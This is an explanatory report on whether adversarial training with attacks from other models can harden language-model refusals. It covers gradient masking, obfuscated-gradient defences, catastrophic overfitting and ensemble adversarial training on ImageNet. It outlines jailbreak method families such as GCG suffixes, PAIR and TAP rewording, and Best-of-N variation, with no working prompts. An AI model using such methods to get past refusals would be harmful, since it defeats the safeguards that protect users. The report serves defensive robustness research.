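# Can adversarial training on attacks from other models harden language model refusals?

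## Refusals, jailbreaks and adversarial training

Adversarial training is a way of making a machine-learning model harder to fool. A developer attacks the model, or borrows attacks made elsewhere, and trains the model to behave correctly on the attacked inputs. Researchers developed the method in the 2010s for image classifiers, which label pictures. Since about 2023 they have also tried it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to stop users from getting around the models' refusals.

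### How a model comes to refuse

A language model builds its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. Training on huge amounts of text lets it continue almost any request, including harmful ones. An early version of GPT-4 would help even with unsafe requests, according to *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). OpenAI trained later versions to refuse them.

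That training is a separate, later stage. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) names three common methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from such comparisons without first building a separate model of people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI system compares the answers. Developers include requests they have ruled out as harmful, and for those the preferred answer is a refusal. This makes the opening words of a refusal very probable after a harmful request, but not certain, and the ability to write the harmful answer may well still be in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

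A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a harmful request instead of refusing. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, describe jailbreaking as a search for a prompt P, of any length, for which JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True, where G is a given harmful goal. LLM(P) is the model's answer, and the judge is a person or program that decides whether the answer fulfils the goal. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, add that the attacker starts from a request the model would normally refuse and transforms it. Their judge compares the answer only with the original request, because the wording of the transformed one may no longer show what the attacker wanted.

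### What the attacker knows

Attackers differ in how much access they have to the target model. Those with the least access cannot query the target while developing an attack. They can instead develop it on a surrogate, which is another model with public weights, and then use it on the target unchanged. This is called a transferred attack. A black-box attacker can do the same, but also has an ordinary user's access to the target and can send prompts, read the replies and adjust the attack. A white-box attacker has the target's weights and gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, places a range of gray-box attacks between black-box and white-box, such as attacks by someone who knows a model's architecture but not its weights. It considers black-box attacks the most practical and says the main reason to study white-box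 attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

Adaptive attacks do not fit neatly on this scale, because they depend on knowledge of the defence. An attacker who learns that a developer has trained a model against one kind of trick can switch to another, with or without the weights. NIST, which treats adaptive attacks as a kind of white-box attack, notes that Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 published defences by designing attacks for them. Attacks that predate a defence are therefore a weak test of it on their own. Chao and colleagues say that transferred attacks made on undefended models give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate.

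### The min-max problem

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave adversarial training the form that later work starts from:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, such as a picture's pixel values, and y is its correct label. These pairs come from a distribution 𝒟, and 𝔼 is the average over it. The model's weights are θ, and the loss L grows as the model's output gets further from y. The attacker adds a change δ to the input from the set 𝒮 of allowed changes, which for pictures usually means changing each pixel value by no more than some small amount.

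In the formula, the attacker maximizes the loss by finding the most harmful allowed change, and the developer minimizes that maximum by finding weights for which even this change does little harm. If the loss is small at the worst allowed change, it is small at every allowed change, so a good solution also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they stay inside 𝒮. Nobody computes the maximum exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and pulls the input back whenever a step leaves 𝒮. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures and the final losses were very similar, which is decent evidence, though not proof, that PGD had not missed a much worse change nearby.

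A toy case shows what the formula does. Take a single input made of two numbers, x = (0.4, 0.1), whose correct label is "positive". The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and answers "positive" if the score is above zero. The loss is 1 minus the score, or zero once the score reaches 1. The attacker may move each number by up to 0.2. Compare two candidate models:

| Weights | Score | Loss | Score after worst change | Worst-case loss |
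|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 6) | 1.0 | 0 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| B: (2, 0) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Ordinary training selects A because its loss is zero. But an attacker who lowers both numbers by 0.2 changes the input to (0.2, −0.1), and A's score drops to 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, a wrong answer. B puts no weight on the fragile second number and still scores 0.4. Adversarial training selects B because its loss under attack is 0.6, compared with 1.4 for A, although B's loss on the original input is slightly higher.

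Suppose the attacker works on B and then uses the result on A. B uses only the first number, so the attack is (0.2, 0.1). A scores 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 and answers correctly. Anyone who tested A with this transferred attack alone would wrongly call it robust. Real networks show a similar gap. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained got 46% right under their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% under transferred ones.

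### What changes when the input is text

An attack on a language model has to swap whole tokens, whereas an attack on an image can change pixel values slightly, so gradients are only a rough guide to which swap will help. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are also about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre processor, to optimise one such string against a model of 7 billion parameters, and adversarial training requires thousands of attacks.

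A deeper problem is how to define the set 𝒮. For images, a limit on δ makes sense because the picture has to keep showing the same thing. If the attacker replaces a cat with a dog and the classifier answers "dog", the classifier is correct. But a harmful answer from a language model is harmful whatever the prompt, so there is no meaningful bound on the attacker, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*. It is also unclear what should count as an attack. Asking a model to repeat a harmful text that the user has supplied produces harmful output but reveals no new weakness. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, describe the change as a shift from label invariance (same answer under small changes) to output safety (no harmful answer under any prompt).

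This removes most of the min-max formula's appeal. Its guarantee covers only 𝒮, and nobody can search all possible text, so every method for language models trains on a manageable part of it, in the hope that the robustness extends to the rest. Rando and colleagues conclude that there is little hope of defences with principled foundations. Their conclusion concerns guarantees, and a method without one can still lower the attack success rate, though only experiments can show whether it does.

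The main classes of attack amount to different choices of which part of the space to search:

- Suffix attacks, of which GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) is the best known, append to the request a string of tokens found by automatic search, usually gibberish to a human reader.
- Rewriting attacks have an attacker model reword the request, either from a stock of persuasion strategies (PAP) or by revising after each of the target's replies (PAIR and TAP).
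- Repeated random variation, as in Best-of-N (BoN), makes many small surface edits to a request and tries them until one gets through.
- Embedding perturbations leave the words alone and shift the numbers that represent them inside the model, which takes white-box access.

The list is incomplete, since Xu and colleagues count seven types, including attacks that build up over several turns of conversation. Embedding perturbations matter more as a training tool than as a threat, because they bring back the small, continuous δ used with images. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues train on them for that reason in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024). However, most perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any text that a person could type, a drawback that *MixAT* (2025) emphasizes.

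The loss changes as well. A picture has one correct label, but a harmful request has countless harmful answers, and a model can avoid them all by refusing everything. Mazeika and colleagues therefore combined three terms. In the notation of *MixAT*, leaving out the averages over the training data, they are

$$L \;=\; \underbrace{\log p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid\hat{x})}_{\text{away}}\;\underbrace{-\,\log p_\theta(y_s\mid\hat{x})}_{\text{toward}}\;\underbrace{-\,\log p_\theta(y\mid x)}_{\text{usefulness}}$$

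where p_θ is the probability the model gives to an answer, x̂ is the attacked request, ŷ a harmful answer to it and y_s a refusal. In the last term, x and y are an ordinary request and a good answer. Lowering L makes the harmful answer less probable and the refusal more probable, while the last term keeps the model answering ordinary requests. Mazeika and colleagues found that without it the model could slide into refusing every prompt. Hu and colleagues use a different safeguard, a penalty that grows as the model's output on ordinary prompts drifts from what it was before the training.

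The exact form of the away term matters. Mazeika and colleagues originally wrote it as −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the harmful answer, and *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) still uses that form. Cutting p from 1% to 0.01% lowers −log(1 − p) by only about 0.01 but lowers log p by 4.6, so training with log p keeps reducing p long after the original version has almost no effect. Xhonneux and colleagues use log p, with cut-offs to keep this effect from becoming excessive. They could not find a model that was both robust and still somewhat useful with the original version.

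Strictly, the attacker no longer maximises the same quantity that the developer minimises. The attacker looks for the input that makes one particular harmful answer likely, and the developer minimises a sum of three terms. The training guards against harmful answers in quite different words only if it generalises beyond that answer.

### Test sets and scores

Researchers usually measure attacks by their attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 text-only and 110 involving images. It reserves 410 of the 510 as a test set that nobody may use to tune an attack or a defence. JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful behaviours, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic.

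Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of the evaluated answers alone could shift the attack success rate by up to 30%. Scores also depend on the judge. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 cases. Matching set phrases agreed with the experts 56% of the time, HarmBench's classifier 78.3%, and the language model Llama-3-70B, with a suitable prompt, 90.7%. HarmBench's classifier had agreed with human labels about 93% of the time on HarmBench's own validation data. Some of this disagreement is over what counts as harmful, rather than error. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues more generally that robustness tests inherit the ambiguities of alignment, the problem of specifying what a model should do.

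A single attack's success rate can also make a defence look stronger than it is, since different attacks break different requests. The worst-case success rate counts a request as broken if at least one attack in the test set breaks it. For one adversarially trained model in *MixAT*'s comparison, no single attack broke more than 42.5% of the 40 requests, but the worst-case success rate was 70%.

A model that refused everything would score perfectly on all these measures, so they need to be paired with a measure of how often a model refuses harmless requests. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts worded like harmful ones, such as a question about killing a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Meta removed that system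 prompt after criticism, and without it the model fully refused 14%.

### Two kinds of attack from other models

An attack can come from another model in two senses. Someone can craft it against a surrogate model, by searching for an input that breaks the surrogate, or another model can write it, as when an attacker model composes a persuasive rewording. A GCG suffix computed on a surrogate fits only the first sense, because no model wrote it. When PAIR runs directly on the target, only the second sense applies, because a model writes the prompts but the target's replies steer them. Both senses apply when PAIR runs on a surrogate and the stored prompts are replayed on a different model.

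Image research dealt mainly with attacks crafted against another model, and ensemble adversarial training, introduced in 2017, trains the classifier on these. Language-model research also studies attacks written by another model, and the difference may matter a good deal. Hu and colleagues distinguish prompts that exploit the quirks of one model, among which they place GCG and BoN, from natural prompts, which they use a language model to write. They argue that the first kind generally fails on other models, while natural prompts tend to draw harmful answers from many models because those models learned from much the same text. If they are right, who wrote an attack could matter more than which model it was aimed at.

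The question is whether training a language model on attacks written by or against other models makes it refuse harmful requests more reliably under attacks unlike any in its training. A second question is how many harmless requests the training also makes it refuse.

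## Gradient masking: when a model only looks robust

The idea of training on attacks from other models came from a failure of earlier adversarial training. In the mid-2010s, researchers trained image classifiers on attacks generated against those same classifiers, which then resisted such attacks well. But some of the classifiers were much easier to fool with images generated using a different network. The training had left many of their errors in place and had largely changed the gradients, so an attacker who followed the gradients no longer found the errors. Researchers call this gradient masking.

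### Hidden errors and absent errors

Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) illustrate gradient masking with a thought experiment in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* Suppose a classifier outputs "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". A tiny change to the picture shifts these numbers slightly, and the attacker can use the gradient to find changes that make "cat" more likely. Now let the same network output only its top label. A tiny change no longer alters the output, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. But the network still mistakes exactly the same pictures for cats. The attacker can train their own smooth model, craft the attack on that, and use it on the original network, where it very often succeeds.

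In terms of the min-max formula, a model is robust at an input x if the loss stays small for every change δ in the allowed set 𝒮. A model masks its gradients if some δ in 𝒮 produces a high loss but following the gradient does not lead to it. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term for models without "useful gradients". A masked gradient can be zero, too noisy to be useful, or pointed the wrong way. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) counts all of these as masking, whether or not the developer intended them. A gradient-based attack fails in the same way on a robust model and on a masked one, so you can't distinguish them by the attack's success rate alone. Masking also doesn't protect against attackers who never compute a gradient, such as chatbot users who reword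 their requests.

Papernot and colleagues measured an early case of gradient masking on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They trained a classifier on attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then tested it with changes of 0.3. Attacks computed on the classifier itself fooled it 10.12% of the time, while attacks transferred from a substitute model fooled it 38.54% of the time. When they trained on changes of 0.3 instead, the rates fell to 0.91% and 1.31%. So how badly adversarial training masks gradients depends on the strength of the training attacks.

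### Masking by design

In these cases the masking came about during training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use a separate name, obfuscated gradients, for defences whose design makes masking inevitable. They found three types:

- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, usually because the defence includes a step with no derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros (0.66 becomes 1111110000), and a row like that changes in jumps.
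- Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomise the input or the network. A gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that feed their output back in as input many times over. The computation then behaves like an extremely deep network, and its gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

Attackers have a known way around each type. They can replace the step that has no derivative with a smooth approximation, average the gradient over many random draws, or rewrite the problem to remove the long loop.

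Numerical errors can shatter a gradient unintentionally, so the distinction between design and accident isn't always clear. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for voting data that were often so confident, with outputs of exactly 1 and 0, that the limited precision of computer arithmetic made their gradients zero.

### Two solutions to single-step training

The masking that matters most for adversarial training is the kind a model acquires from cheap attacks. The multi-step attack PGD needs a new gradient for every step, which makes training several times slower. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one:

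$$x_{\text{FGSM}} = x + \varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and ε is the most that any pixel may change. The formula approximates the loss as linear around x, so each pixel contributes separately and the attacker does best by moving every pixel the full distance ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, note that FGSM is guaranteed to find the worst allowed change if the gradient is constant throughout 𝒮.

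A developer who trains with FGSM minimises the loss at x_FGSM in place of the true maximum. The weights θ then affect the result in two ways. They determine the loss on the attacked picture, but they also determine which picture the attack produces, because the attack uses the model's own gradient. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, point out that a sufficiently flexible model can therefore reach a minimum in at least two very different ways. One is robustness:

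$$L(\theta^*, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y)\;\approx\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta^*, x+\delta, y)\;\approx\;0$$

No allowed change does any harm, so the attack finds none. The other is what they call a degenerate minimum:

$$L(\theta^*, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y)\;\ll\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta^*, x+\delta, y)$$

Harmful changes exist, but FGSM no longer produces them.

A small bump in the loss near the input can mislead FGSM. Suppose the input is a single number, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.2 in either direction. The loss is 2.0 at a change of −0.2, falls steadily to 0.09 at −0.01, rises to 0.11 at +0.01, and then falls slowly to 0.10 at +0.2. At the unchanged input, the loss increases to the right, so FGSM moves 0.2 to the right, where the loss is only 0.10. That leaves nothing for training to correct, even though moving 0.2 to the left would give a loss of 2.0.

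Two other attackers do better. The first jumps 0.1 in a random direction before computing the gradient. Half of the time the jump goes left, past the tiny rise, and the gradient there points the rest of the way to 2.0. The second attacker uses a surrogate whose loss has no such rise and falls from left to right. Its gradient points left, so the transferred attack reaches 2.0 immediately.

Tramèr and colleagues compare the degenerate minimum to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way the designer did not want. To prevent this, they propose ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the training attacks from frozen models, whose gradients the model being trained cannot affect.

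### The Inception v3 measurements

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice, using a version of Inception v3, a Google image classifier. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had adversarially trained it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a close variant of FGSM that takes one step toward the class with the lowest predicted probability. They had found that their model resisted single-step attacks and that multi-step attacks transferred poorly between models, so they concluded that the model should be safe from black-box attackers.

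The table gives top-1 error, the share of pictures for which the model's first guess is wrong. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 16/256 of its range, and the random-step attack uses half of that for the random step.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| White-box, single step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Worst of 20 transferred attacks | 51.2% | 40.8% |
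| White-box, two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| White-box, random step, then single step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The trained model looks almost immune to the single-step attack used in training, with an error rate less than five points above its rate on clean pictures. Training cut the error by 43 points on that attack, but by only about 10 on the worst transferred attack and 15 on the attack with a random step. So training made the model somewhat more robust, but the usual test exaggerated the gain several times over.

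The last two rows also show that the two-step attack is weaker than the random-step attack on the trained model, even though it computes two gradients instead of one and is stronger on the ordinary model. Near the original picture, following the trained model's gradient helps the attack less than stepping in a random direction.

Tramèr and colleagues also compared the directions of single-step and multi-step attacks using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average fell from 0.13 in the ordinary model to 0.02 in the trained one. A similarity of 0.13 is well above chance, because an Inception picture has about 268,000 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a similarity within about 0.002 of zero. The single-step attack therefore roughly matched the direction of the stronger attack in the ordinary model, and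 most of that agreement disappeared in the trained one. The gradient's average length grew from 0.10 to 0.17, so the masking here comes from sharp local curvature, not flatness.

A third measurement compares the loss that the attacks reach. The single-step attack reached 19% of the multi-step attack's loss on the ordinary model, but only 7% on the trained model. The single-step attack had also become weaker in general. Pictures crafted on the trained model fooled an undefended Inception v4 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for pictures crafted on the ordinary Inception v3. If the trained model had merely memorised what the training attacks look like, attacks crafted on it should still have worked on a network that had not been trained on them.

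The size of the effect depends on the network. In Inception ResNet v2, a larger classifier, the two-step attack still caused a higher error rate after adversarial training (41.6%) than the random-step attack (37.5%), though transferred attacks still caused more errors than the plain single-step attack. On MNIST, one small network that randomly dropped part of each input during training showed little of the effect.

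### How the collapse happens

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) later documented networks becoming masked during training and called this catastrophic overfitting. On CIFAR10, FGSM training that started each attack from the original picture produced a network with 85% accuracy on clean pictures and 0% under PGD. Starting each attack from a random point instead raised accuracy under PGD to 44%, and a slightly longer step raised it to 46%. That was close to the results of training on PGD itself, which takes far more computation, so single-step training does not have to fail.

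Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a random start helps because it makes the average change smaller, and the straight-slope approximation is more accurate over a smaller distance. Plain FGSM with a shorter step did equally well without the randomness (45.35% against 45.60%). With a random start but a larger allowed change (10/255 per pixel, where Wong and colleagues had used 8/255), accuracy fell to 0% again. In a run without the random start, the collapse came around epoch 23, an epoch being one pass through the training data. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so a developer who watched only the FGSM figure would have thought training was suddenly going very well.

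In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) repeated the experiment and saved the network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, the cosine similarity between the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean pictures rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights in small steps from a robust average of recent checkpoints to the collapsed network. Along the way, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while 69–77% of the robustness disappeared.

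This casts some doubt on the comparison with reward hacking, at least for this small network. The collapsed weights did not even have a lower training loss than the robust ones. Pan argues that training noise makes the weights drift in a direction where the loss is nearly flat, so nothing pulls them back. Pan therefore resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD drops, which prevented collapse in every run with a suitable base method. But this requires regularly testing the network with a stronger attack than the one used in training. Three-step PGD was too weak for this test, because the accuracy it measured rose to 86% after the collapse, at a point where ten-step PGD broke the network.

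### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking that an evaluator can notice without already knowing the attack that gets past it. None of them should occur if the attacks are working properly. In each, an attacker with more freedom or more information does no better than one with less.

- Single-step attacks beat iterative ones. An iterative attack can search more thoroughly, so if it does worse it has probably become stuck. The CIFAR10 network of Mądry and colleagues shows the healthy order: its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 50.0% under seven steps of PGD.
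- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones. An attacker who has the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can, including transferring an attack from elsewhere. Inception v3 failed this check, with 40.8% error against 26.6%.
- Attacks without a limit on the change fall short of 100% success. With no limit, the attacker can replace the picture altogether. Mądry and colleagues criticised an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy against changes of up to 0.7 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture uniformly grey.
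- Random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss. If blind guessing, with 100,000 or more tries within the allowed set, beats following the gradient, then the gradient is a poor guide.
- A larger allowed change does not raise the success rate. Every small change is also available to an attacker who may make large ones. Success that rises and falls as the limit grows, as *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports for one of its classifiers, points to a fault in the attack.

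### The defences of ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose inventors claimed robustness to white-box attackers without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Using attacks adapted to each defence, and staying within the limits its inventors had set, the team broke six of these seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partly, with an attack that succeeded 45% of the time. They left out ensemble adversarial training because Tramèr and colleagues had claimed only black-box robustness for it.

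In its inventors' tests, thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR10 under a white-box attack but only 67% under transferred attacks, which is the second warning sign. The adapted attack reduced accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding held at about 50%, so adding the encoding made the model less robust. Athalye and colleagues think the training attack was too weak for the model to learn to resist stronger ones.

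One result of the case study later needed a correction. Athalye and colleagues had reported reducing accuracy to 0% against Stochastic Activation Pruning, a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, found that Carlini's re-implementation had left out a step, which weakened the defence. Against the correct version the attack mostly failed, even with over 10,000 iterations. They then checked for the warning signs and found that attacks transferred from the undefended network succeeded 70% of the time, while the direct attack stayed below 50%. An attack that took its gradients from the undefended network cut accuracy to 0.1%, so the original verdict was right even though the evidence for it had been faulty.

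The two defences without obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. One was the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues note that its inventors had checked for all five warning signs. The analysis of the two solutions suggests why it held up. A small kink in the loss next to the picture can mislead a single-step attack, but an attack with many steps and a random start can move past it. The degenerate solution is therefore much harder to reach when the training attack comes close to the true maximum of the loss. Such training takes more computing time, and researchers at the time had trouble making it work on a dataset as large as ImageNet.

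The other defence that survived, cascade adversarial training, is closer to this report's subject because it uses attacks from another model. Its inventors trained one network, crafted iterative attacks on it, and added these to the training data of a second network, which also trained on single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its claimed robustness. The defence did not mask its gradients, but it was not very robust either. Its accuracy was about 15% against changes half the usual size, where PGD training kept over 70%.

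### When none of the signs appears

Other researchers began to use the five signs as a test that a defence could pass, although Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add, shows none of the five signs. In one experiment on 100 ImageNet classes, the noise raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When they averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.50%, lower than without the defence.

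A warning sign is therefore good evidence that something is wrong with the evaluation, but the absence of all five is only weak evidence of robustness. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding attacks that average over noise, but say that even these may not expose every case. The checks also have practical limits. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out that black-box attacks in particular can take a lot of computation and depend heavily on their settings.

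Evaluators still miss cases that known tests would catch. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-examined a recent defence for image classifiers and found masking that two existing tests would have revealed. One test simply plots the loss around an image in two directions, one toward a known error and the other random. For this defence, the plotted surface was spiky, with so many local minima that an ordinary gradient attack was unlikely to succeed.

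## Ensemble adversarial training in image classifiers

Gradient masking hinders only attacks that use the model's own gradients, so Tramèr and colleagues added attacks computed on other networks to the training data. They also considered training on stronger multi-step attacks, which takes far more computing time, and training a second network to generate the attacks, which needs careful tuning so that neither network overpowers the other. Using attacks from already trained networks avoids both problems.

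### The algorithm

The developer needs one network to train and a few frozen ones, which can already do the same task and whose weights no longer change. Training then repeats three steps for each batch of pictures:

1. Pick an attack source at random: either one of the frozen networks or the network in training.
2. Compute single-step attacks on that source for half of the pictures in the batch, and replace the originals with the attacked versions.
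3. Update the network in training so that it does better on the whole batch, clean and attacked pictures alike.

Tramèr and colleagues trained three networks on ImageNet in this way. The first, an Inception v3, had three attack sources: itself, a frozen ordinary Inception v3 and a frozen 50-layer ResNet. The second, also an Inception v3, added a frozen Inception ResNet v2 as a fourth source. The third, an Inception ResNet v2, used itself, a frozen Inception v3 and a frozen Inception ResNet v2.

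The frozen networks' attacks don't change during training, so a developer can compute them all in advance. With four sources, only about one batch in four needs a fresh attack, and the average batch takes less computation than in ordinary adversarial training. But the Inception networks needed 280 passes through the data, compared with 187 for the earlier model that trained only on its own attacks. The team attributes this to harder attacks and smaller batches.

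### Why the model cannot weaken a borrowed attack

A network that trains on its own single-step attacks can reach the degenerate solution by making those attacks harmless. With an attack δᵢ from frozen network number i, the loss is

$$L\big(\theta,\; x+\delta_i,\; y\big)$$

Changing θ cannot alter δᵢ, so the loss falls only if the network gets better at classifying that particular attacked picture. A small bump in the loss around the original picture no longer helps. Tramèr and colleagues describe this as decoupling the attacks from the model being trained.

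Decoupling has a price. Since δᵢ is only one of the allowed changes,

$$L(\theta,\; x+\delta_i,\; y)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\; x+\delta,\; y)$$

A small loss on an attack borrowed from another model shows only that the network resists that attack, whereas a small maximum loss covers every allowed attack. Tramèr and colleagues argue that the borrowed attack is still a good approximation of the worst case, because attacks that fool one network often fool others. The approximation may get worse during training, since the network learns to resist the borrowed attacks and they don't change in response.

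The method also leaves some room for masking, because a third or a quarter of the attacks come from the network being trained, which can still weaken them as before.

### A theorem about future attackers

Nobody can train on every model an attacker might use, so the method has to work against attacks from models left out of training. Tramèr and colleagues use a theorem from domain adaptation to support the claim that it can. Domain adaptation is the study of models that are trained on some kinds of data and then used on another. Here the attacked pictures from each frozen network are one kind of data, and the future attacker's pictures are another. Informally, a model that resists the training attacks will also have limited error on the future attacker's pictures, provided that this attacker is not "much stronger" on average than the attackers used in training.

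The formal version, slightly rearranged, is

$$R(h,\mathcal{A}^*)\;\le\;\hat{R}(h,\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}})\;+\;\text{disc}(\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}},\mathcal{A}^*)\;+\;\text{(sampling terms)}$$

Here R is the expected loss of model h on pictures from the future attacker 𝒜\*, and R̂ is its average loss on the training attacks. The sampling terms shrink as the training data grows. The discrepancy, disc, measures how much the training attackers differ from the future one. Any two models that the training could have produced give the same answer on some fraction of a training attacker's pictures and some fraction of the future attacker's. The discrepancy for that training attacker is the largest gap between these two fractions across all such pairs of models, and the formula averages it over the training attackers.

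Suppose the loss counts errors, the model gets 5% of the training attacks wrong, and the discrepancy is 0.02. The theorem then limits the error on the new attacker's pictures to about 7%. If the discrepancy is 0.6, the limit is 65%, which is almost no protection.

The guarantee therefore depends on the condition about the future attacker, which nobody can check before that attacker appears. The bound is also probably very loose for deep networks. They are flexible enough that some pair of them will agree on nearly all the training attacks and disagree on most of the new ones, which pushes the discrepancy toward its maximum. Tramèr and colleagues say that stronger guarantees seem out of reach for tasks as large as ImageNet, and they rely on experiments instead. I read the theorem as a statement of when the method should work, not as evidence that it does.

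### The ImageNet results

Tramèr and colleagues tested the models with 20 attacks crafted on three networks not used in training (an Inception v4 and two ResNets). They assumed an attacker who knows the training procedure and the architectures but cannot query the target. The table gives top-1 error in percent, and the last column shows the error under the worst of the 20 attacks.

| Network and attack sources | No attack | White-box, single step | Worst transferred attack |
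|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, itself only | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Inception v3, three sources | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception v3, four sources | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2, itself only | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Inception ResNet v2, three sources | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

With three sources, the worst transferred error fell by 6.8 points for Inception v3 and by 7.5 points for Inception ResNet v2. These figures include pictures that the networks get wrong without any attack. With those subtracted, the error caused by the worst attack fell by roughly half, from 18.8 to 10.4 points for Inception v3 and from 14.7 to 6.8 for Inception ResNet v2. Error on clean pictures was slightly higher than for undefended networks of the same design, by 1.6 points for the three-source Inception v3, 2.2 for the four-source version and 0.6 for Inception ResNet v2.

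The method also reduced gradient masking. Against the Inception v3 trained only on its own attacks, a single-step attack reached 7% of the loss that a multi-step attack could reach. This rose to 13% with three sources of attacks and 18% with four, almost the same as in an undefended network (19%). Two gradient steps again did more damage than a random step followed by one gradient step, as expected when gradients are informative.

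The strongest transferred attacks in the test were plain single-step ones. Multi-step attacks did more damage to the network they were made on but transferred poorly to others, and attacking all three held-out networks at once didn't help. This matters a great deal because the networks had trained on single-step attacks, the same kind that was most dangerous in the test.

### Decoupling or diversity

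Borrowing attacks from other models decouples the attacks from the model being trained and makes them more diverse. Comparing the two Inception v3 versions gives some idea of which effect matters more. Adding a fourth source reduced the worst transferred error by only 0.6 points, about what chance alone could produce with 10,000 test pictures, but white-box single-step error rose from 30.0% to 43.3%. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the rise to the smaller share of the network's own attacks in training, a quarter instead of a third. They conclude that the main benefit comes from decoupling, though diversity can bring a marginal improvement.

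The rise in white-box error is probably not entirely bad. An attacker with the weights should do at least as well as one without them, and the four-source network is the only one in the table where this is clearly true. The three-source network presumably had some of the same weaknesses, but a single-step attack could not find them.

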